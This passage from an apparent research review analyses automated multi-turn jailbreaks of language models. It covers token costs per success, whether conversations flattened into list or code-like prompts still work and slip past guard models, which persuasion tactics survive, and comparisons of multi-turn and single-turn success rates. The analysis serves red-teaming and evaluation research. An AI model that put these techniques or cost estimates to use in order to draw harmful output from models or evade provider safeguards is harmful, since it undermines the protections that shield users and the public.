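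Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks and found that the method of writing messages mattered more than the rules for rewording and retrying them. Over several full runs per behaviour, Crescendo's method, which uses a single fixed strategy, got most of its successes early. XTeaming's method, which uses separate plans, took more runs to reach about the same level of success, so attackers may not need elaborate planning.

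The team then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with XTeaming's rules for revising and retrying. The combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models, with up to 20 exchanges allowed. A single judge scored its success rate at between 18.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99.4% on Ministral 3 8B. The choice of target can therefore change the average number of attacks needed for one success about fivefold, even when the attack stays the same.

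MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks with one another and includes no single-turn attacks, so it cannot show whether a conversation works better than one well-written message.

### The price of a conversation

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. They charge more per token for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. A conversation uses more input than the new messages alone, because the model rereads the whole history at every turn.

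Suppose each user message has u tokens and each reply has r. At turn t the target reads t messages and t − 1 earlier replies, or tu + (t − 1)r tokens. Adding this up over n turns gives

input = nu + (u + r) × n(n − 1) / 2

and the output is nr. This assumes no discount for text that the provider has cached from the previous turn. For five turns with u = 100 and r = 400, the input is 500 + 500 × 10 = 5,500 tokens and the output is 2,000. Five separate single-turn messages of the same length would need only 500 input tokens.

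The attacker model and the judge add to the bill. Assume that the attacker model reads 500 tokens of instructions and the conversation so far before writing each message. The judge reads each reply along with 600 tokens of instructions, and writes a verdict of 100 tokens. Nogueira and colleagues give the list price of Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If Opus plays all three parts, the five-turn conversation costs about 17 cents:

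| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5,500 | 2,000 | $0.078 |
| Attacker | 7,500 | 500 | $0.050 |
| Judge | 5,000 | 500 | $0.038 |
| Total | 18,000 | 3,000 | $0.165 |

Actual costs are of the same order of magnitude. Nogueira and colleagues paid $104.77 for 682 five-turn conversations, or 15 cents each. Their messages and replies were longer than in the example, but some of the models were much cheaper than Opus. When Opus was the target, it processed about 20,600 input tokens per conversation. The formula gives 19,500 if replies are as long as those Opus wrote as the target and messages are as long as those it wrote as the attacker, so it is fairly accurate for a real conversation. *AMT-X* (2026) reports a lower cost of 6.7 cents per attack, more than two thirds of which was spent on the target models.

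The judge's share of the bill depends on how often it is used. It accounted for about 1% of Nogueira and colleagues' bill because an inexpensive model read each transcript only once, at the end. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), the judge rated every reply in more than 72,000 calls and accounted for 60 to 70% of a bill of about $600. Developing the method cost another $150 in calls.

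More complicated attackers cost more. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes one that uses about 53,200 tokens per conversation, mostly because it rereads the whole history at every turn to update its plan and its assessment of the target. At the Opus price, that costs between $0.27 and $1.33, depending on the mix of input and output. It succeeded more often than the attacks it was compared with but still used the most tokens per success.

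### Paying for failures

As with human red teaming, the cost that matters is the cost of a success, including the runs that fail. *TRACE* (2026) gives the formula:

cost per success = average spend per behaviour / ASR

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses a different measure because ASR counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. This measure lowers a success's score by at most 20%, depending on the number of steps, and gives every failure zero regardless of its cost. The division in *TRACE* is therefore a better guide to spending.

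Failed runs are also the longest. The attacker that Feng and colleagues trained usually needed two turns when it succeeded on HarmBench, while its failed runs averaged 7.6 turns. With the message lengths and prices above, running the target model costs about six times as much in a failed run as in a two-turn success.

A single ten-turn conversation costs about 46 cents across all three roles, which serves as an upper bound for MT-JailBench's small budget. The target's input is 23,500 tokens over ten turns, more than four times the 5,500 over five. Real runs under that budget would cost less, because many stop early and none goes beyond five turns. At Crescendo's success rates under both controls, the upper bound is 68 cents per success on GPT-4o and $2.49 on GPT-5. At Crescendo's 3.8% success rate on GPT-6 Astra, it would be about $12.

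Each human success against RR cost about $14 in labour at the $20 an hour that bounty hunters earned, or $70 to $175 at professional rates. Automation is therefore probably 5 to 20 times cheaper than bounty labour on targets like GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and the gap is wider for professionals. The comparison is rough because the people and the programs attacked different models, and nobody has measured how long a person would need on Astra. On a hard target, a low success rate can cancel most of the savings from cheap conversations.

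Training an attacker can bring the success rate back up, at a fixed cost. The training in *SEMA* used a small open model as the practice target and cost about $50, assuming $3 an hour for the graphics processor. Practising against a closed model would mean paying for every reply. The *SEMA* attacker generated roughly 30 million tokens during training. If a target at the Opus price generated as many in return, its replies alone would cost $750, or less than $5 for each of 159 behaviours. The attacker may need retraining when the developer changes the target model.

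Automation saves time more reliably than it saves money. *NEXUS* (2025) timed Crescendo at 65 seconds per behaviour against Llama 3 8B, whether or not the attack worked. At that speed, one program could attempt 240 behaviours unsupervised in a little over four hours, whereas the human attacks in the Scale AI study took 60 to 90 hours for each defence.

Multi-turn attacks also don't necessarily require more calls than automated single-turn attacks. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 9.5 calls per success for XTeaming, a multi-turn attack, and 35.3 for PAIR, a single-turn attack that drafts one prompt after another. Those figures include the attacker model's calls and come from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests.

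### The work that remains

With an automated attacker, nobody has to type the prompts or wait for replies, and trying one more behaviour costs much less. A failed attempt uses tokens rather than hours of a person's time, and the token bill is small for weak targets but noticeable for strong ones.

A person still has to check the judge, and this can easily cost more than the attack. If someone paid $20 an hour takes two minutes to read a recorded success, the check costs 67 cents, about as much as the tokens for a Crescendo success on GPT-4o. Foot-In-The-Door recorded almost five successes on GPT-4o for each one that three judges accepted, so checking them all would take about ten minutes and $3.30 for each real success. A tester can check a random sample and correct the total, but someone who needs a particular answer to be right has to check that answer.

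On technical subjects, a specialist has to check whether an answer is harmful. A judge model can recognise that a reply about chemistry is detailed and fluent but may not be able to tell whether it would work. At the $100 to $250 an hour assumed earlier, ten minutes of expert checking costs $17 to $42, many times the price of the conversation. Automated attacks are cheapest where any reader can recognise a harmful answer, as with Nogueira and colleagues' essays, but those are seldom the behaviours that worry developers most.

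Outsiders also face two obstacles that these token bills don't include. Providers limit how many requests an account may send in a given time, and they can close accounts that keep asking for prohibited material. An automated attacker is more exposed to both than a person at a chat window, because it relies on sending many requests quickly and most of its runs against a strong target end in refusals. An attacker who loses an account has to open another, perhaps with a new payment method, and spread out the requests to avoid notice. Neither obstacle affects developers testing their own models or anyone running a downloaded open-weight model privately.

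## Does a multi-turn jailbreak still work when it is rewritten as one prompt?

Red teamers and attacker models both spend most of their effort finding a conversation that works. Anyone can then reuse that conversation, most simply by flattening it, which means putting all the user messages into one prompt. If flattened prompts work as often as the original conversations, a tester could collect human attacks once and try them all on every new model for very little money.

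*M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *One-Shot is Enough*) tested this on 537 human conversations and four models. When the conversation and its single-prompt version each get one attempt, their success rates differ by less than 2 percentage points on average, and the single prompts usually draw fewer of the most harmful answers. The paper's main claim is that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points, but that figure allows three attempts for the single-prompt version and one for the conversation.

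### How the M2S study worked

The conversations come from MHJ, the dataset of successful attacks that Li and colleagues' red teamers wrote against defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Ha and colleagues used a program to copy each conversation's user messages, without rewording them, into three formats: a bulleted list, a numbered list, and a list inside a few lines of Python-like code. The target model answers the whole list in one reply.

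For comparison, the team replayed each conversation by sending the same messages one at a time, and scored only the last reply. They ran the experiment once on each of four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o also judged the replies.

The judge followed StrongREJECT, which grades each reply from 0 to 1, so the team needed a cut-off to turn grades into successes. Two AI safety experts read the last reply of each MHJ conversation and agreed on whether it was harmful. The team then tried different cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F1 score, a measure of how well the judge matched the experts:

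F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P (precision) is the share of replies at or above the cut-off that the experts called harmful. R (recall) is the share of the replies the experts called harmful that reach the cut-off. A low cut-off catches nearly every harmful reply but lets in harmless ones, and a high cut-off does the reverse. F1 was highest at a cut-off of 0.25, and at 0.26 on JailbreakBench, a separate dataset that three people had labelled.

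The M2S study counts a reply as a success if it scores at least 0.25, which is a low bar. Under StrongREJECT's formula, a reply rated only 2 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness reaches that score. Nguyen and colleagues require a score above 0.5 in their own tests. Because the formula gives only multiples of 0.125, this means a score of at least 0.625, or two ratings that add up to at least 7. For the same reason, raising the M2S cut-off from 0.25 to 0.26 would exclude replies rated 2 and 2.

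The experts' labels support a low threshold for deciding whether a reply is harmful at all, but they do not show that a reply scoring near that threshold would be much use to anyone. So it helps that Ha and colleagues also report how often replies got the top score of 1.0.

### One attempt against three

These are the success rates at the 0.25 cut-off, in percent of the 537 conversations:

| Target | Replayed conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like list | Best of three formats |
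|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

The last column counts a conversation as a success if any of its three flattened versions succeeded, whereas the original conversation was replayed only once. The paper's headline success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, and its gains of 3.6 to 17.5 points over the replay, all come from that column.

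The three middle columns give a fairer test because they compare one flattened prompt with one replay. The flattened prompt scores higher in six of the 12 comparisons and lower in the other six, with an average gain of about 1.8 points. The average gain for the best of three is 11.0 points, so about 9.2 of those points come from having three attempts to choose from.

Flattening probably helps on some models and hurts on others, which the average also hides. With 537 conversations, chance could easily produce a gap of about 5 points between two success rates. Five of the six rises are larger than that, all on GPT-4o or Mistral 7B. Only two of the falls are that large, one on Llama 3 70B and one on GPT-4o mini.

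To support the headline claim, Ha and colleagues would have needed to replay each conversation three times and count a success if any run worked. A target's replies usually vary from run to run, and the variation builds up over a conversation because each reply becomes part of the target's next input. Suppose 60% of conversations always work on a model, 20% never do, and 20% work half the time. Replaying each conversation once would give a success rate of 70%, and taking the best of three replays would give 77.5% with the same attack.

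Nobody knows how much the real conversations would have gained from three attempts. If the target model was set to produce deterministic output, three replays would be identical and gain nothing. A fair comparison would then use three slightly different versions of each conversation, since the flattened prompts also came in three versions.

Even plain harmful requests succeed more often when the model answers each one many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 such requests to Llama 2 7B, and their StrongREJECT-style judge found no successes with one reply per request but successes on half the requests with 100 replies each, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

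They also showed that extra attempts can decide which of two attacks looks better. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewords requests led one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 points, but the rewording attack could draw up to 25 replies per request and the other only one. When both could draw at most five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The team also had to change how that attack searches, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such a mismatch to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

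Ha and colleagues list the best-of-three figures among their study's limitations because a real attacker may be unable to test every format. That seems a minor problem, since most attackers can send three prompts. But those attackers can also replay a conversation three times, which the study leaves out.

### Fewer of the most harmful answers

The results are less favourable to flattening when only replies with the top score count. These are the percentages of conversations that drew one:

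| Target | Replayed conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like list | Best of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 44.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.7 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.0 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 19.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 12.1 | 24.4 |

A single flattened prompt did worse than the replay in 10 of the 12 comparisons and averaged 4.9 points lower. On GPT-4o mini, the bulleted list halved the rate of top-scoring replies. Trying all three formats and keeping the best result still beat the single replay on every model, by 9.4 points on average, so the advantage here comes from the extra attempts.

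Whether flattening helps therefore depends on the score required to count as a success. Flattened prompts have a small average advantage at a threshold of 0.25, but a larger disadvantage at 1.0. Flattening lowers the average score, which reflects the whole range, by about 0.01. Flattened prompts might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model will break its rules, but someone who wants a detailed answer would do better with the conversation on most of these models, if each version can be tried only once.

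The team's scoring method may explain part of this pattern. In a replay, the judge scored only the last reply, so an attack would count as a failure if the target gave harmful help on the fourth message but refused the fifth. A flattened prompt gets one reply to the whole list, so the judge could count harmful help with any item, and more flattened replies would meet a low scoring threshold. That single reply also has to cover several questions, which leaves less room for detail on the last and most harmful one.

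### Two other sets of conversations

Ha and colleagues repeated the test on 300 conversations from CoSafe, where later messages refer back to earlier ones, and on a set of 600 longer attacks called ATTACK_600. They used the same four targets. The table shows the average change in success rate compared with a single replay, in percentage points:

| Conversations | Single-format comparisons that rose, fell or stayed level | Average change, one format | Average change, best of three |
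|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 6, 6, 0 | +1.8 | +11.0 |
| CoSafe | 7, 4, 1 | +2.6 | +14.8 |
| ATTACK_600 | 9, 2, 1 | +5.9 | +25.5 |

Flattening looks better here than on MHJ, though most of the best-of-three gain again comes from the extra attempts. The results are more mixed for the average score, which falls by 0.01 on CoSafe and rises by 0.05 on ATTACK_600.

The best evidence for flattening comes from the code-like format, which beat the replay in 11 of 12 pairings of model and dataset, with an average lead of 6.6 points across all 12. The best-of-three objection does not apply, because an attacker who used only this format would have had no extra attempts. However, the format was picked out after seeing the results, and on MHJ it drew fewer top-scoring replies from three of the four models.

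The format itself may make a request more likely to succeed, whether or not the request started as a conversation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, compares several categories of attack. Structured wrappers had one of the two highest average success rates, along with role-play and templates. Ha and colleagues could have checked whether the format alone helps by putting the plain harmful request into the same three formats. If that worked nearly as often as the rewritten conversations, the red teamers' messages would be adding little.

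### A guard model and the tactics

Ha and colleagues also claim that flattened prompts are better at getting past guard models. They tested the attacks on Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. It labelled 66.1% of the original conversations safe, compared with 56.6% of the bulleted lists and 58.5% of each of the other two formats. Each format therefore did worse than the original, by 7.6 to 9.5 percentage points. Only taking the best of the three formats for each attack beat the original, at 71.0%.

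To attack a system protected by a guard model, an attacker needs one prompt that gets past the guard and gets the target model to comply. The study tested guard and target separately, so its best-of-three figures for the two cannot be combined, because the format that gets past the guard might be one that the target refuses. A company that watches for repeated suspicious prompts might also notice the two versions that the guard caught.

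The team then looked at which tactics survive flattening. They labelled the conversations with 26 tactics, and one conversation could have several. A tactic gained when a conversation went from a score near 0 to at least 0.75 after flattening, and lost when it went from at least 0.75 to 0. Five of the tactics show the pattern:

| Tactic | Conversations using it | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
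| Adding irrelevant instructions as a distraction | 39 | 12 | 1 |
| Discouraging apologies | 21 | 6 | 0 |
| Placing the task in a context | 463 | 81 | 11 |
| Inventing a moral dilemma | 77 | 13 | 4 |
| Asking the model to continue after a refusal | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Ha and colleagues conclude that the last two tactics depend on the back-and-forth of a conversation. This makes sense, especially for the last one, because a flattened prompt contains no earlier refusal to continue from. But a single conversation put that tactic at the top of their list of losses, and two other conversations that used it gained. Conversations that invented a moral dilemma gained about three times as often as they lost. No tactic lost in more than 11 conversations, so these data cannot show which tactics need several turns.

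The gains are probably overstated too. If the team used the highest of the three flattened scores, a loss required all three formats to score 0, while a gain required only one to score well. The single-format results on MHJ showed six rises and six falls, so they give no reason to expect gains to outnumber losses so heavily.

### A replay is weaker than a red teamer

The M2S study compares flattened prompts with replayed messages, not with a person who adapts to each reply. Each new target wrote its own replies, which the next message might not fit. In the detective novel example, the attacker might ask about a torn letter because the chatbot has just mentioned one. If another chatbot never mentions a letter, the replay still sends that question, whereas a person would ask something else.

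Refusals cause a similar problem. If the target refuses the second message of a replay, the refusal stays in the history and the remaining messages are sent unchanged. A red teamer would change approach or start again. A flattened prompt has no refusals in the middle, which may be one reason it can beat a replay. If so, beating a replay would be weak evidence of how it compares with a live attack.

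The choice of conversations may have tilted the results the other way. Red teamers had already shown that every MHJ attack could work as a conversation, but the attacks were not selected for working as lists. This could matter most on models that resemble the original targets, such as Llama 3 70B, which comes from the same family. On that model, all three formats did worse than the replay on MHJ. On ATTACK_600, whose attacks were not selected for working on defended Llama models, two of the three formats did better than the replay and one tied.

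A cleaner test would be to rewrite each successful conversation as one prompt and send it to the same model that the red teamer had just broken. All the original conversations would have succeeded, so any success rate below 100% would show how much is lost in the rewriting. Ha and colleagues did not test any of the four defended models from the original study.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, come closest to this test. They ran five Crescendo attacks by hand against RR, the model with circuit breakers from the Scale AI study. They then put each conversation into a single user message, this time keeping the model's earlier replies, and report that this version "generally still works". They also cite Aqrawi and Abbasi (2024), who found that Crescendo attacks could often be condensed into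 shorter single prompts.

Five conversations are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that the target need not have written the earlier replies in separate turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the method is impractical because the attacker has to supply the model's side of the conversation. An attacker who has just finished the conversation has the model's replies, but also already has the harmful answer. The method could still be useful for attacking a second model with a conversation that worked on the first, but this requires the first model's replies, which are missing from MHJ.

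*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026), which trains guard models on flattened conversations, lists MHJ among the attacks whose messages do not depend on the target's replies. This fairly describes how people use the dataset now, but the red teamers read the target's replies as they wrote those messages. Kim, who was also a lead researcher on M2S, repeats the 17.5-point figure without saying that it is a best-of-three result.

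### Newer models and automated formats

The same group later tried to find better formats automatically. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a language model analyzes how existing formats performed and proposes new ones. A program tests the proposals on GPT-4.1, keeps the best and repeats. The group raised the cut-off for success from 0.25 to 0.70 because the existing formats already did so well at 0.25 that there was little basis for selecting better ones.

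The search ran for five rounds and produced two new formats, but on GPT-4.1 neither did as well as the best old ones. Among the old formats, the bulleted list and the code-like list each succeeded on 52.0% of 50 prompts, and the numbered list on 34.0%. The new formats succeeded on 47.5% and 37.5% of 40 prompts each. With samples this small, most of the differences could be due to chance. Success also did not improve from round to round, starting at about 50% and ending at about 38%.

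Kim and colleagues then tested all five formats on five newer models, with 100 prompts for each pairing of format and model. Averaged over the models, success ranged only from 33.2% to 36.6% across the formats. The code-like list, which had done best in the original study, came third. The differences between models were much larger:

| Target | Average success over five formats |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 64.8% |
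| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Because of the prompts used, it is doubtful that this shows flattening still works on some newer models or that others are immune. The researchers drew on a pool of 268,403 conversations, only 496 of them from MHJ. About 88% came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic made for training chatbots, and much of that dataset is ordinary requests for help.

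The sampling program drew equally from 12 sources, so MHJ had more weight than its size alone would give it. But six of the sources were the helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, so about half of the test prompts would have come from mostly harmless conversations. The judge was told to assess whether the reply addressed the user's request, so a good answer to a harmless question could count as a successful jailbreak.

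This may explain the 47.0% on Claude 4 Sonnet, which gave a top-scoring harmful reply to only 2 of 70 requests in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests. It also casts doubt on the zeros for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have answered at least some prompts well if half were ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues report a higher share of refusals on these two models, but refusals alone are unlikely to explain 1,000 failures out of 1,000. A technical fault, such as empty or cut-off replies, seems more likely. The researchers warn that a zero in their test does not mean a model is immune.

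They also found that longer replies tended to get higher scores from their judge, GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.34). This may be because longer replies are more helpful. But if a judge gives higher scores for length alone, it will inflate the scores of any format that makes the target write more, as a list of questions probably does.

The follow-up does not test multi-turn attacks, so it cannot replicate the first study's comparison. None of these later papers replays the original conversations three times either. The evidence that a conversation rewritten as one prompt works as well as the original still comes mainly from four models released in 2024.

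### What flattening saves

Ha and colleagues present flattening as a more efficient alternative to multi-turn attacks, partly because it uses fewer tokens. MHJ conversations averaged 2,732 tokens, including the model's replies before the last message, while flattened prompts averaged 1,096, or 60% fewer. The reduction was 72% on CoSafe and 84% on ATTACK_600.

The 60% figure understates how many tokens one flattened prompt saves, because it leaves out the history that the model rereads at every turn. Without caching, a five-message conversation of this length would use about 7,400 input tokens, nearly seven times as many as a flattened prompt. But the headline success rates require all three formats. If each prompt is 1,096 tokens long, the three total about 3,290 tokens, which is more than the 2,732 in the paper's comparison but less than half of 7,400.

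Rewriting a conversation as one prompt saves about 3 cents of input at the rate used earlier, $5 per million tokens. The red teamers' labour cost far more, about $6 to $14 per successful jailbreak even at bounty rates. Flattening doesn't reduce that labour, because every prompt in the M2S study came from a conversation in which a person had already jailbroken a model.

The saving comes from reusing existing attacks. A developer could send all 537 attacks in all three formats to a new model for about $9 of input tokens, plus the cost of the replies and the judging, and no red teamer would have to type anything. The set would still lack any attack that the original red teamers did not think of.

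The M2S study used only multi-turn attacks that had already succeeded, so it could not show whether flattening removes the need for conversation. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to write the list of messages without seeing any replies, and record how long it took and how often it worked. Many multi-turn attempts fail, and nobody has shown that a red teamer could tell in advance which lists will work.

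*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an automated search that doesn't need a red teamer's transcript. The program writes an entire made-up dialogue, varies it to find a version that works, and sends each version to the target in a single call. Each attempt is simpler than a conversation, but the effort needed for a success still depends on how many dialogues the program has to try.

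## Which succeeds more often when the two are compared directly?

In principle, the best multi-turn attack cannot be weaker than the best single-turn attack, because an attacker who may hold a conversation may also stop after one message. *SEMA* calls single-turn jailbreaks a special case of multi-turn ones for this reason. Let S be the set of single-turn strategies, M the set of multi-turn strategies, and ASR(a) the success rate of strategy a on a given target and list of behaviours. Every strategy in S is also in M, so

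max ASR(a) over M ≥ max ASR(a) over S

This holds only if both attackers can start new conversations equally often. An attacker confined to one conversation could do worse than one who sends the same messages in separate conversations, because every refusal stays in the history.

The argument also concerns the best possible attacks, which nobody has. Real programs try only a tiny share of the possible strategies, and allowing more turns gives them more to search through. A program that holds conversations can easily do worse than one that writes good single prompts. Only experiments can show which kind of attack succeeds with less effort, which is what matters in practice.

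### Five turns against one

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps between multi-turn and single-turn attacks. Its attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 86% of the time when allowed up to five turns, and 35% when allowed only one. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, and the attacker model was xAI's Grok-3 mini. GPT-4o mini judged each reply using a version of the StrongREJECT rubric. If it recorded a failure, the attacker model read the reply and wrote another message in the same conversation.

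The budgets did not match. The five-turn attacker could send five messages and had five chances to satisfy the judge, while the single-turn attacker had one of each. If five separate messages each succeeded 35% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 = 1 − 0.116 = 88.4%

Repeated single messages could in theory match the five-turn result, but they would probably fall short of 88% because some requests are harder than others, which makes repeated attempts at the same request correlated.

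*Not All Turns Matter* has data on how much correlation between repeated attempts matters for the same target. An untrained attacker model succeeded on 23.1% of HarmBench behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt and 40.9% with three, whereas three independent attempts would have reached 54%. If AutoAdv's requests vary in difficulty about as much (modelled with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe varying probabilities), five single-turn attempts would succeed about 66% of the time, and about 20 points would be due to the conversation. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different requests and attackers, but it shows that the benefit of conversation could be much smaller than 51 points without being zero.

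A proper control for a five-turn attack would give the same attacker model five new conversations with one message in each, and stop at the first success. The control should have two versions. In the first, the attacker writes each message without access to the earlier replies, which measures the value of extra tries. In the second, the attacker has the earlier replies but the target does not, which adds the value of feedback. Any remaining advantage for the five-turn attack would come from the target having the earlier exchange in its context.

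AutoAdv also stores patterns from its successful prompts and reuses them on later requests. Every run in such a test should therefore start with an empty store. Otherwise the attacker with more turns will also carry over more patterns from earlier requests.

The scoring in AutoAdv is unclear too. A reply counts as a success if its "rejection score" is below 0.5, but the published formula adds the ratings for convincingness and specificity to that score. More convincing and specific replies would then look more like refusals, unless the weights on those ratings are negative. Reddy and colleagues describe the weights as adjustable but do not give their values.

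Reddy and colleagues argue that long exchanges wear down a model's defences. Their results are consistent with that, but also with the defences staying the same while the attacker gets more tries.

### Requests chosen for failing in one turn

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful requests and compares them with single-turn prompts for the same requests. In the five categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

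This almost certainly means 44.8 percentage points. The paper also reports gains of 54.0% and 34.6% over the next-best set of attacks, and in its results these are differences between success rates (83.3% minus 29.3%, and 74.8% minus 40.2%).

Picking categories for their low single-turn scores exaggerates the gain, because some of those scores will be low by chance. Suppose single-turn prompts have a true success rate of 40% in all 26 of the benchmark's categories, and a test uses 30 prompts for each. The five lowest measured rates would average about 28%. Retesting those five categories with the same kind of prompt would show a gain of about 12 points. The effect would be smaller with more prompts per category. Reporting the gain as "up to" some figure exaggerates it further, because that figure is the largest gain of the five.

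A bigger problem is probably that the team selected the multi-turn conversations for success but not the single-turn prompts. A program generated conversations and tried them on four open models, and the team kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the pairings of model and judge. It rewrote some of the inconsistent ones and discarded the rest. The single-turn prompts were the unfiltered output of one method, ADV-LLM, a model trained to add text to a request so that a target is more likely to comply.

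ADV-LLM's success rate also varies widely between target models. In *SEMA*'s tests on HarmBench, it succeeded on 69.2% of behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B, 29.6% against GPT-4.1 mini and none against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Its results against one model are therefore weak evidence of how well single-turn attacks in general would do against another.

A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids most of the selection. Song and colleagues took 50 requests unlike those in their dataset and had the trained programs write new conversations for them. These are the success rates in percent:

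| Target | Plain request, one turn | 2 to 6 turns | 7 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The multi-turn conversations gain only 3 to 13 points over the single-turn column, which gives the success rate of the original harmful requests with no attempt to disguise them. A good single-turn jailbreak could easily score higher than these conversations. Each single-turn rate is also based on only 4 to 7 successes out of 50 requests.

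Conversations in the finished MultiBreak dataset succeed 63% to 68% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the judge, while the new conversations succeeded 20.8% of the time. This difference shows how much selection can affect success rates, though some of it may come from the requests, since the team chose the new ones to be unlike the old.

### The same number of calls to the target

The comparison in *Not All Turns Matter* is fairer because it gives single-turn attacks roughly as many calls to the target model as multi-turn attacks get. It tests three single-turn attacks and several multi-turn ones on three open-weight models, using 414 behaviours (159 from HarmBench, 55 from JailbreakBench and 200 from WildJailbreak). Each multi-turn attack got one attempt per behaviour, of up to five turns.

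The table gives success rates in percent, weighting the three lists equally. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies for the first four columns of results. The last two columns show the overall average when other judges scored the replies.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | All targets | All, Llama Guard 4 | All, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn** | | | | | | |
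| PAIR | 29.8 | 26.4 | 4.2 | 20.1 | 34.4 | 20.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 71.2 | 47.5 | 3.9 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 3.3 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 36.3 |
| **Multi-turn, untrained** | | | | | | |
| ActorAttack | 37.3 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 41.2 |
| Crescendo | 55.8 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 23.8 |
| MUSE-A | 44.5 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| XTeaming | 44.5 | 35.6 | 35.1 | 38.4 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
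| **Multi-turn, trained** | | | | | | |
| Siren | 73.2 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.7 | 67.4 |
| TROJail | 78.8 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.4 |
| The paper's attacker, trained on one target | 90.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| The paper's attacker, trained on two targets | 89.6 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 77.7 |

On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the best single-turn attack beat all four untrained multi-turn attacks. This held for all three judges, although the lead on Qwen was under one point with Llama Guard 4. The single-turn attacks also used weaker attacker models. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo used Qwen2.5 7B to write their prompts, while the four multi-turn attacks used GPT-4o for writing or planning.

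On gpt-oss-20b, the result was the opposite. No single-turn attack averaged more than 11% with any judge, while the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack and XTeaming reached 31% to 42%. But two other multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and MUSE-A, mostly stayed below 10%, and with GPT-4o as the judge, both did worse than the single-turn attack Jailbreak-R1.

Another result in the paper makes it less likely that ActorAttack and XTeaming did so well on gpt-oss-20b because of GPT-4o's help. Before training Qwen2.5 3B as their own attacker, the researchers tested it in five-turn conversations. PAIR used a larger model from the same family and could also send five messages, but it sent each in a new conversation. Both attackers read the target's replies, and HarmBench's classifier judged both.

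The table compares their success rates and gives the cost of the target's tokens per success. That cost is based on the prices and message lengths used earlier for Claude Opus 4.7 and assumes every attempt uses all five messages.

| Target | PAIR, success | Conversation, success | PAIR, cost per success | Conversation, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.8% | 43.0% | $0.18 | $0.18 |
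| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 23.2% | $0.20 | $0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.2% | 20.8% | $1.25 | $0.37 |

Single messages were cheaper than conversations on Llama 3.1 8B, and the two cost about the same on Qwen2.5 7B. On gpt-oss-20b, the conversation succeeded about five times as often as single messages and cost less than a third as much per success. With HarmBench alone, the averages correspond to 36 of 159 behaviours for the conversation and 5 for PAIR, a gap far too large to be chance.

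This is probably the closest available test of what happens when the target sees the earlier exchange, but the two attackers had different instructions, and the conversational ones may suit gpt-oss-20b better. PAIR's cost is also overstated, because most of the replies it gets from that target are refusals, which are shorter than the 400 tokens assumed here.

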